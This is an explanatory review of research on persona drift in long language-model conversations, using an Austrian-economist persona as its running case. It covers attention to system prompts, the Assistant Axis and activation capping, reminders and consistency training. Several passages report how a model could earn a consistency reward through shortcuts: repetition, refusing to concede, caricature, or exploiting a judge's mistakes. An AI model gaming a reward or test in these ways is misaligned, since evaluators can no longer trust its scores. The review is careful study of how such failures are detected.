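A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list over dozens of layers. Some directions in the space of these numbers correspond to recognisable features, such as a topic, a tone or a kind of speaker. Researchers can measure how far an activation points in one of these directions. They can also push it further in that direction, which they call steering.

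Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and draws information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) illustrates this with the words "Michael Jordan plays". One head carries information about "Michael" to "Jordan". Later layers combine the two and retrieve what the model has stored about the player. Another head carries this to "plays", where the model can predict "basketball".

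The system prompt also influences a reply at round 60 through attention. Attention heads can take information from the prompt itself or from the persona's earlier replies, which the prompt helped shape.

### Fading attention to the system prompt

Suppose the prompt telling a model to answer as an Austrian economist has 50 tokens. If an attention head spread its weight evenly, the prompt would get 10% of the weight in a conversation of 500 tokens and 0.5% in one of 10,000. Real heads don't spread their weight evenly, but the example shows why the prompt might lose its influence in a long conversation.

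In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into an experiment that is now mainly of historical interest. Two copies of the chatbot LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt from a set of 100. One might be told to reply in French and the other to be very happy. At each round, the researchers replaced the user's message with a probe such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and a short program scored the answer, for example by how likely it was to be French.

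Over 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's. It also drifted when the partner had no persona. GPT-3.5 followed its prompts more consistently, but its score still fell by about 10%.

To look for the cause, Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt,

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_{t,i},$$

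where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $i$. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Simple dilution can't fully explain this pattern, because the model's own words also lengthen the conversation. Li and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, in which the model's words stay close to directions set by the prompt while the user's words introduce new ones. But their proof leaves out large parts of the network and treats the user's words as random or unfamiliar directions.

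The measurement is also limited to 12 conversations and one of 1,024 attention heads, in a model with a tenth as many parameters as the one that drifted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that drift and fading attention occur together.

#### Turning the attention back up

Their remedy, split-softmax, increases the prompt's share of attention in every head without retraining the model. It replaces each weight with

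$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $k$ lies between 0 and 1. At $k = 1$ nothing changes, and smaller values strengthen the prompt. If the prompt has 4% of the attention and $k$ is 0.5, its share rises to $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 20%. Each prompt token then gets five times its old weight, and every other token keeps about 83% of its own. The weights still add up to 1.

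Li and colleagues found that strengthening the intervention made the chatbot more stable but less accurate on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that they inserted into the conversations. Two alternatives also lowered accuracy. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages, and the other, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the chatbot to its prompt at least as well as either alternative, though it did better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later on. These comparisons used only five of the 100 prompts.

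The success of split-softmax is weaker evidence for the explanation than it may seem, because strengthening the prompt could offset drift from any cause. A stricter test would raise attention to the prompt only to its first-round level and check whether the drift disappears.

#### Evidence against a simple version

Conversation length alone doesn't determine how much a persona weakens. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested fictional characters over 100 rounds, and the characters faded much sooner during ordinary tasks than during interviews. Attention may still be involved, since an interview fills the conversation with in-character replies that attention heads can attend to. If so, the share of attention that goes to the system prompt isn't what matters most.

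*ContextEcho* reports that compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary, doesn't reliably undo drift in coding sessions. This is only moderate evidence against the expectation that shortening the conversation should also help, because those sessions involved default assistants and a summary may preserve whatever in the history caused the drift.

Attention also depends on the text the model is currently processing. A question about central banks may draw attention back to a prompt that mentions Austrian economics, while a request for a shortbread recipe is less likely to. Fading attention alone doesn't predict how the persona will change. Li and colleagues' chatbot moved toward its partner's persona, which looks more like the influence of the conversation than a return to the model's default views. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that deference to the user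 may add to this effect.

### Position on the Assistant Axis

The second line of work looks at the activations themselves. *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu and colleagues, looks for a direction that separates the default assistant from everyone else the model can play. It uses three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers found the direction as follows:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and had another model write five system prompts for each.
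2. Under each prompt, the tested model answered the same 240 questions, which made 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role.
3. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the default assistant:

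$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}.$$

The result is the Assistant Axis. A separate analysis that looked for the main ways the roles differ found nearly the same direction. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, close to the default assistant.

The researchers place a reply on the axis by averaging the model's activations over the reply and taking the dot product of that average with $v$. A high value means the model is working much as it does in its assistant role.

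#### Which messages move the model

Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each combination of topic and models. The tested model had no system prompt. It stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but not in those about therapy and philosophy. The philosophical conversations were about AI and self-awareness, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a user discusses Hayek.

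The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the last reply. Replies tended to fall near the assistant end after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and far from it after demands that the model reflect on itself, emotional disclosures and requests for a particular authorial voice. So the model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on its previous position, although a user's message also reflects the conversation that led up to it.

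One of their case studies shows an assigned persona slipping. They told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its first replies were far from the assistant end. Questions about the broker's background moved its replies further away, while requests for explanations moved them back. After enough explanations, the replies were within the assistant's usual range. Qwen had gone along with earlier requests, but it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs. This resembles what happened to the fictional characters during ordinary tasks.

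In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual shift when a model played a human user. They compared the model's activations when it reflected on a dialogue as the user and as the assistant, and took the average difference as the direction of the user role. In 100 simulated conversations of 20 to 40 messages, activity along this direction declined over the conversation. Describing the user's demographics raised the average level but made the decline steeper. Replies with more of this activity were more like real users' messages, though the correlation was only 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for length.

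#### The axis can't tell one school from another

The Assistant Axis measures what sort of speaker the model is playing, and angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant on it. Austrian and Keynesian economists may also be equally far from the assistant. If so, an Austrian persona could adopt the model's default view of the minimum wage without moving along the axis.

Economist personas may also start out near the assistant end, where the researchers found analysts and consultants. When they told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. It claimed to come from São Paulo only after they steered it away from the assistant end.

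The axis would be a poor explanation for a school's reversion if the school's policy answers changed without its position on the axis changing, or the reverse. The existing evidence suggests a loose connection. In Qwen, the correlation between a reply's distance from the assistant and how often the next reply was harmful was 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation.

#### A remedy for the wrong persona

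Lu and colleagues wanted to keep the assistant from drifting, so they developed activation capping, which stops activations from moving too far from the assistant end. At several layers, it applies

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is its position on the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Take $v$ to have length 1 and $\tau$ to be 5. An activation at 7 stays where it is, because the minimum is 0. An activation at 3 gives a minimum of −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and moves it up to 5.

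With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious persona, without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. It also kept Qwen from encouraging a user's delusions. The researchers describe the value they chose for $\tau$ as roughly the default assistant's typical position.

That choice makes sense for the assistant, but the cap could also pull a model away from a school it has been assigned. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role of the information broker but steered the user toward legal alternatives. A related experiment, which pushed Llama toward the assistant end without a cap, changed the positions that personas took. A writer who was supposed to argue for the subjugation of women instead recommended education and training programmes for them. That change is welcome, but the same push might turn an Austrian economist's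 opposition to the minimum wage into support for a moderate one.

No published test seems to have applied capping to an assigned school of thought, or to any other harmless persona with political views. The four ability tests measured instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, so they wouldn't have detected the loss of a role. The effect could also be small, because an economist persona near the assistant end may rarely fall below the cap. A tester with an open model could find out by asking the linked questions at the start of a conversation, before any drift, with and without capping.

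Jeong and colleagues steered in the opposite direction, pushing Qwen 3.5 9B toward the user role while it played a struggling mathematics student. Its writing became somewhat more like that of real students, but at the strongest setting it expressed doubt in 57% of its messages, compared with 39% before steering and 34% for the real students. When the prompt also described an individual student, strong steering made the simulation less like that student. Steering a model away from the assistant role might similarly exaggerate an Austrian persona instead of making it more faithful.

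A direction specific to the role seems more promising. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) found that adding a role instruction shifts a model's activations consistently, and that the activations of a model working in a team differ depending on whether it keeps to its role or oversteps it. To find a direction for a school of thought, a tester could contrast the answers of Austrian and Keynesian personas to the same questions, which would cancel out what the two economists share. The resulting direction should reflect doctrine more than profession, though it could still reflect differences in vocabulary.

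#### How much of the assistant stays in a persona

A persona may never fully replace the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the small model Gemma-3-4B in its default role with the same model playing a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The four personas kept many of the assistant's features. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for every speaker, including the dog. Characters in stories the model wrote largely lacked these features.

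The researchers could also bring the assistant back during a role-play by amplifying certain early features, and it then began to comment on how it would play the part. If larger models work similarly, a persona may slip after only a small internal change, because the assistant was already active underneath it. The teacher was the persona most like the assistant, and an economist who explains things to a user may well be close to the assistant too.

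Other findings suggest that a persona can change more than how a model expresses itself. *Where is the Mind?* reviews work on an internal direction that tracks whether the model represents a claim as true, and reports that this direction depends on the persona. It is an open question whether this extends to contested claims such as "a minimum wage costs jobs". If it does, reversion would change what the model treats as true as well as what it says.

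### A persona that no longer says "I"

A persona can also disappear because the software stops sending it to the model. In February 2026, a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. Its operator suspected that the series of automated checks it had just gone through had gradually displaced the persona.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, found a different cause. The software sent the persona only when a session began, and on later turns it sent only the prompt of the underlying coding tool. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 while the 21 earlier messages stayed in place, so the model could still read what Paul had said but no longer had instructions to be Paul. When the persona stayed in the system prompt, none of 46 tests reproduced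 the failure, even when they replayed the original conversation word for word.

This accident made a clean experiment possible:

| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| Persona in the system prompt on every turn, then automated checks | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Persona on the first turn only, then automated checks | 37 of 40 failed |
| Persona on the first turn only, then a conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
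| Persona removed, then restored for the test message | 10 of 10 spoke as Paul again |
| Persona present, removed and restored within one conversation | 5 of 5 spoke as Paul again |

A session failed if the model referred to Paul as someone else, didn't recognise that a user was writing to it, or answered with the code meant for automated checks. A single automated check caused failures in all ten sessions, and fifteen checks were no worse. In these tests, the change was abrupt and fully reversible. The conversation alone could also maintain the persona for a while if it contained enough of Paul.

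The failure was sometimes hidden. When the user contradicted the model, it went back to chatting normally in 13 of 37 sessions. But when Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the prompt. Under the original scoring rules, which he revised after coders disagreed, the figures were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. In another test, leaving Paul's name out of the greeting made all ten agents seem normal, but they all identified themselves as Claude when asked.

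A persona can mention its underlying model without slipping. It slips when "I" refers to the model instead of the persona. All 17 agents that kept their prompt said that they were Paul and also named the model they ran on. Similarly, an Austrian persona can admit to being a language model and still answer as an Austrian.

#### What this means for a school

Fraile Navarro interprets the result as a return to the model's default identity. But the remaining system prompt belonged to a coding tool, so the model may have just followed the instructions it still had. The experiment covers one model and one piece of software, and it measured who the model claimed to be, not its opinions. The automated checks differed from the human conversation in content as well as in who wrote them.

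The distinction is still useful when the persona speaks for a school, because a judge model that checks only for Austrian content could count "Austrians expect a minimum wage to cost jobs, but the evidence is mixed" as a success. The tester should therefore record whether the persona states the school's conclusion as its own view.

In *ANIMASK*, a character's interview score didn't predict how much the persona changed the model's choices, so asking the persona about itself isn't enough. When the persona's choice differed from the model's default, the default was usually more cautious.

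Evidence against this explanation would be easy to find. If the model starts supporting the minimum wage while the software still sends the full prompt and the model still calls itself an Austrian economist, neither a missing prompt nor a lost first-person role can explain the change.

### Telling the causes apart

A tester who sees an Austrian-school persona reverse its position at round 60 can copy the conversation and try several changes on the copy. The table lists what each explanation predicts. These predictions extrapolate from results on other kinds of persona, and it is hard to find a test that combines the changes on a persona speaking for a school of thought.

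| Check | Attention to the prompt has faded | The model has moved toward the assistant | The prompt is missing and the persona has lost its first-person role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request that the software sends | The persona is in it | The persona is in it | The persona is absent or another role has replaced it |
| Compare 10 and 60 rounds of neutral text, with the same final message | More flips after 60 | Similar at both | Flips at both |
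| Keep the history, but change the final message from a request for a checklist to a question about the economist's life | Little difference in the next reply | A clear difference | Possibly a difference, since only the conversation carries the persona |
| Restate the prompt just before the probe | The position returns at once and fades as text builds up | The position returns, but a few ordinary tasks undo it | The position returns at once and lasts if the software keeps sending the prompt |
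| Ask who is speaking | The persona, less reliably as the conversation grows | The persona or the assistant, depending on the latest message | The assistant, even if other replies seem in character |

Reading the request sent to the model should come first because it takes little effort and can rule out a software fault before anyone studies the model. An operator who sees only the chat window can't do this, since the window doesn't show whether the request included the prompt.

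Restating the prompt does little to distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict that the position will return. Even default assistants that have drifted respond to brief reminders. In *ContextEcho*, inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens brought all 23 tested models closer to their usual assistant manner. The next ten or twenty rounds are more informative than the immediate recovery. If the position doesn't return at all, the persona may have changed its answer because of an argument or fact in the conversation, or it may never have held the position reliably.

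With an open model, the tester can also measure the prompt's share of attention and the position on the Assistant Axis at every cut of the 90-round dialogue. If attention to the prompt falls equally in runs where the persona flips and runs where it holds, fading attention is unlikely to be the cause. The same comparison can be made for the position on the axis. The two may be linked, since a model that draws less on its prompt has less to keep its activations away from the assistant end of the axis. The tester could check this directly by raising attention to the prompt and seeing whether the position on the axis moves back.

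## Reminders and training that keep a position steady

An operator whose Austrian persona slides toward the model's default view of the minimum wage can repeat its instructions, rewrite them, or train the model. A reminder only adds a few sentences to the conversation. Training requires computing power and access to the network, and it can change how the model answers everyone else. (Split-softmax and activation capping also require access to the network, but no retraining.)

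The trials of these remedies used simulated students and patients, default coding assistants, and models trained to favour one side of everyday value questions, but none tested the positions of a school of thought.

### Reminding the persona who it is

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares different reminders and ways of timing them. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about a school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models scored the symptoms the student showed from 0 to 54.

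The researchers tried three kinds of text on the student model. A generic reminder was a two-sentence instruction to remember its persona. A full reminder repeated the whole persona description. For a specific correction, another model compared the student's recent symptoms with those at the start and wrote two to four sentences about what to show more or less of. Each text was in the student model's input for only one reply.

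Generic and full reminders came either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its opening level. Specific corrections came only when the score had moved that far.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Slowing of the later decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Generic, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Generic, after movement | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
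| Full, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full, after movement | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific, after movement | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the part of the conversation that reminders could affect. Over the whole conversation, the specific correction reduced the fall from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61%. Some of the fall may not be drift, since a student who has already described the lost homework has less reason to mention it again.

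Sending reminders only when the score moved had no consistent advantage over a fixed schedule, and a typical conversation received four or five reminders instead of three. An operator can therefore use a fixed schedule and skip the monitoring. Repeating the full description worked modestly better than a generic reminder, which had no significant effect on personas of students with moderate symptoms. A Hayekian who opposes a minimum wage but accepts a minimum income may be a similarly subtle persona, so repeating the full description seems safer.

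The success of the specific correction is harder to interpret because the correcting model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so its corrections partly prepared the other model for the test. The same could happen with a school of thought. If a monitor sees the Austrian persona praise a moderate minimum wage and tells it to return to the argument about job losses, the monitor has supplied the answer to the next probe. The tester should let the monitor see answers to some linked questions and score the persona on others, for example by correcting its view of rate cuts and then asking about bailouts.

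The correction also steered the student back toward its opening behaviour, whether or not that behaviour matched the description. The researchers write that "stability is not validity". If a persona began as a caricature, a monitor like this would return it to that caricature. It would also treat a reasonable concession as drift, so it needs a list of the concessions that the school allows.

#### How long a reminder lasts

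The students' reminders wore off quickly. With a fixed schedule, the score stayed roughly level across intervals that contained a reminder and fell by about five points across the others. (The others include the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast.)

In *ContextEcho*, a reminder lasted much longer. The researchers copied real coding sessions at various points and asked the copies questions such as which programming language they liked best. An assistant would usually disclaim any preference in a fresh chat, but might choose Python after a long session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept the assistant's usual manner. In one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after meaningless text of the same length.

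The remedy, which the researchers call an anchor, is a scripted exchange of four short messages that describes the model as an AI without aesthetic preferences and then shows a one-line answer to a coding request. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the score was still near the maximum about a hundred messages later. Compaction, which summarises the history, had no comparable effect. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, drift changed by an average of −0.03 points (95% interval about −0.07 to 0.02).

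The anchor may have lasted longer than the students' reminders because it stayed in the conversation, along with the model's scripted replies, while the reminders disappeared after one reply. Its content also mattered, since the effect of restating the session's original goal faded even though the restatement stayed in the conversation.

The anchor's success may be overstated for three reasons. An exchange in the same format about unit conversions, with no mention of the assistant's identity, raised the score to 2.00, about a third of the full improvement. The model also read in the anchor that it had no preferences before the researchers asked about its preferences. Finally, the size of the drift depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average drift across the sessions ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 points among five judge models, so they disagreed even about its direction.

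All of this concerns the manner of a default assistant. The same anchor would work against an Austrian persona, because it tells the model to be an assistant without views. An equivalent for a school would restate the persona and its premises, then add a scripted reply that applies them to a question outside the test. The reminder should probably go in a user turn, since four Claude models responded slightly better to the original reminder there than in the system prompt.

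Reminders can also do harm. When the researchers used only the sentence about identity, the models recovered their manner but gave long explanations where they should have given a bare command, and only about 30% of the outputs followed the required format. An Austrian persona that has just received a reminder might similarly bring up credit booms when asked for a train timetable. Li and colleagues also found that repeating the system prompt made their chatbot somewhat less accurate.

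A tester should run the long dialogue with the same reminders the model will get when people use it, and insert the probes just before the next reminder is due, because probes right after a reminder measure the persona at its best.

### Naming the school, listing its premises or quoting its texts

A better original prompt might reduce the need for reminders. The trials of reminders and training don't compare different ways of describing a school, so the comparison below is a proposed trial.

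| Prompt | What the model receives | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "You are an economist of the Austrian school; answer as one." | The model fills in the rest from its training and may produce the school's most quotable version. |
| Premises | The name and about five sentences, for example that bank credit misleads investors, that wages guide people to where others need their work, and that members disagree about bank reserves | Exceptions that the list leaves out may disappear. |
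| Texts | The name and several pages by Mises, Hayek and Rothbard that set out the same premises | The persona may copy the authors' phrases without applying their reasoning, or treat one author as the whole school. |

The prompts, like the profiles of simulated members, should not contain the verdict on any test question. For example, a prompt could include Rothbard's explanation of how low interest rates mislead firms, but not his list of things governments shouldn't do in a recession.

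The text prompt is also far longer than the others. A fourth prompt, with the school's name and several pages about something irrelevant, such as bridge maintenance, would show whether length alone makes a difference. With 40 linked questions, each asked five times in new conversations, the four prompts require

$$4 \times 40 \times 5 = 800 \text{ answers.}$$

The 90-round dialogue then requires another 800 for each prompt that the tester wants to follow further.

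The pattern of results matters more than the total score. If listing the premises improves answers about pairs of policies that share a premise, the model could probably already reproduce the school's verdicts but not connect them. If the texts improve only the ratings of the persona's voice, they have added only vocabulary. The texts might help most when the persona is challenged, because Mises and Hayek answer many objections in them.

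The premise prompt seems the best one to try first. It makes the persona's commitments explicit, and at five sentences it is short enough to repeat in full as a reminder, unlike several pages of Hayek.

### Training a model to stay consistent

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* goes further and rewards a model for keeping its persona. The simulated speakers were patients with a mental health condition, students with a preferred way of learning, and chat partners with a life story. Without this training, a model playing a depressed patient could become cheerful after a few turns of therapy, even though the researchers reminded the models of their roles at every step and regenerated replies in which a model forgot its role.

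They defined three measures. A judge model $J$ returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. For a persona prompt $P$ and replies $r_1, \dots, r_T$, **prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of replies that fit the prompt:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t).$$

**Line-to-line consistency** is the share of replies after the first that contradict no earlier reply:

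$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

**Q&A consistency** uses $K$ questions about the persona. The judge compares the answer that follows from the prompt, $a_k$, with the answer that follows from the dialogue up to turn $t$, $\hat a_{t,k}$:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k}).$$

The two measures can give very different results. As an untrained chat partner, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99 on line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency, which means it almost never contradicted itself but more than a third of its replies didn't fit its persona. Similarly, an Austrian-school persona that supported a moderate minimum wage throughout a conversation would be consistent with itself but not with its school.

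The researchers used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward and trained Llama with proximal policy optimization, a method that makes rewarded replies more likely in small steps. The score rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and it stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. Two other training methods, including ordinary fine-tuning on examples, worked less well.

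According to the abstract, the method reduces inconsistency by over 55%, which is different from increasing consistency by that amount. If a score rises from 0.60 to 0.95, consistency grows by 58%, but inconsistency falls from 0.40 to 0.05, or by 88%. The gains by task are easier to interpret than the 55% figure.

The results also depend on the judge. Its labels matched those of human raters for 74.6% to 90% of the prompt-to-line labels, but for only 49.6% of the Q&A labels for chat partners, which is no better than chance if both labels were equally common. A judge model supplied both the reward and the score, so training could have raised the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Human ratings supported the improvement but covered only ten dialogues by the trained models.

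The researchers warn that their reward may penalise justified changes of view. A patient who improves for good reasons would lose reward, and so would an Austrian economist who withdraws a prediction after learning that the hotel cleaners already earn more than the proposed minimum wage.

### What training can take away

Training can also weaken a model's ability to speak for anyone else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* Post-training is the stage that turns a network trained on large amounts of text into an assistant. The study used questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions that reflect opposite values, such as individual choice and duty to one's group.

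A common form of post-training rewards preferred answers while limiting how far the model may move from its starting point. In theory, the best solution gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training pushes. Suppose that two answers start out equally likely and that one earns one more point of reward. With $\beta = 3$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^3$, about 20, and its probability rises to 95%. With $\beta = 6$ it rises to 99.8%. A slight preference in the training data can therefore nearly eliminate the alternative.

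The researchers deliberately trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side at a time. They then measured three things on questions that the training had left out:

- **Default views:** which action the model chose without further instructions.
- **Steerability:** whether it could follow either side when the prompt described that side's principle and told the model to apply it.
- **Recognition:** whether it could tell which action expressed which side.

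With ordinary fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all questions within a fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell more gradually, usually along with recognition, and both were close to zero for Llama by the end. Longer training and weaker limits on how much the model could change made the loss worse. When the models answered in their own words, the loss came later, and some that no longer picked the opposing action could still argue for it.

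Dierking and colleagues reversed much of the damage by briefly training the final Llama models to recognise both sides. Steerability and recognition both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models' default views changed little. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain some of the recovery.

The training was one-sided by design, and the researchers say it isn't meant to describe deployed models. They also tested single questions, not long conversations. Still, the experiment suggests a simple check for a persona that keeps giving default answers, which is to show the model two answers and ask which one an Austrian economist would give. If the model can't identify the Austrian answer, a reminder that only names the school is unlikely to help. Listing the school's premises may not help either, since the steering prompts in this experiment also stated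 a principle and still failed. If the model can identify the Austrian answer but the persona gives the other one, a reminder or a different model may be enough.

The experiment also suggests that training a model to speak for the Austrian school may make it worse at speaking for the Marxian school. The training may also shift the model's default views, as it did when Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned their debaters. The model's Marxian answers and its default views therefore both need retesting after training.

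Dierking and colleagues propose a way to train for a reward without losing a range of views. The developer sets a target mix, and training penalises departures from it. If $p$ is the share that a view would get from the reward alone and $q$ is its target share, the best compromise is proportional to

$$p^{1-\alpha} q^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward alone would make 95% of simulated Austrians condemn fractional reserves, and the developer wants an even split. With $\alpha = 0.5$, about 81% would condemn them. This could counter the uniformity that preference training produced in Shi and Haupt's philosophers. But the researchers have tried the method in only two small settings, and the right mix of answers across a group doesn't ensure that any one persona keeps its own view.

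### Earning the reward without being faithful

A consistency reward is risky because a model can earn it in ways that make the persona worse. Three shortcuts are especially likely for a school:

| Shortcut | What the Austrian persona does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Answers every question about wages with the same two sentences about signals | New cases, and a score for whether the reply addresses the user's objection |
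| Refusal to concede | Still predicts job losses after the user shows that the cleaners earn $27 and the proposed minimum is $25 | Corrections that remove a premise |
| Caricature | Calls a means-tested minimum income theft, because that sounds more Austrian | Comparison with real members, including Hayek |

All three shortcuts can score 1 on prompt-to-line consistency if the prompt only names the school. They may also do well on line-to-line consistency, and repetition almost certainly will, so adding the other two measures to the reward would not solve the problem. The researchers could include valid corrections in the training and reward the persona for responding to them, but a test would still have to check for all three shortcuts. Reminders can also encourage these shortcuts, especially if they tell the persona never to give way.

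### A rule for passing

The remedies need a test that a model can't pass by using any of these shortcuts. The rule below combines the linked questions, pushback, long dialogue and human comparison. Its thresholds are examples, and a tester should settle on thresholds before seeing any results.

| Test | The persona passes if |
|---|---|
| Linked questions | At least 18 of 20 links hold on the school's side, using the majority of five answers to each question and counting refusals as failures. |
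| Pushback without new facts | Pushing toward the default causes fewer than 10 more flips per 100 conversations than a neutral request to reconsider. |
| Pushback with a sound correction | It withdraws the affected claim in at least 9 of 10 cases and keeps the premises that the correction doesn't touch. |
| Long dialogue | The share of answers with both the school's verdict and the school's reason falls by less than 10 percentage points over 90 rounds. |
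| Human comparison | Simulated members take both sides of the school's known disputes, are about as reliable as real members, and differ from them in their correlations no more than two random halves of the real members usually do. |

If a persona's usual answers fit together and it gives them 90% of the time, it would pass the linked questions in more than 99% of attempts. The Austrian persona in the earlier invented results would fail. Pushing it toward the default produced 28 more flips than asking it to reconsider. Over 90 rounds, the number of its answers with both an Austrian verdict and an Austrian reason fell from 68 to 36 out of 80.

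The persona has to pass every test, because averaging the scores could hide a caricature's failure to resemble real Austrians behind its good scores on other tests. A tester who has only a table of published authors, and no survey of members, should report that the persona passed a partial comparison with humans.

Requiring a persona to pass every test also rules out some good ones. A faithful persona with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests will pass all five only about 77% of the time. If a persona narrowly fails one test, it is therefore worth repeating that test with new questions before abandoning the remedy.

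The test questions should not appear in training or be visible to any monitor that writes corrections, and the judge should be a different model from the one that supplied the reward. An operator can start with a full reminder on a fixed schedule, then try a prompt with premises, and turn to training only if both fail. However, each attempt gives an unfaithful persona another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 10% each time, the chance of at least one pass in four independent attempts is 34%. The operator should therefore reserve a second set of questions and use that set only once, to test the remedy that passes.
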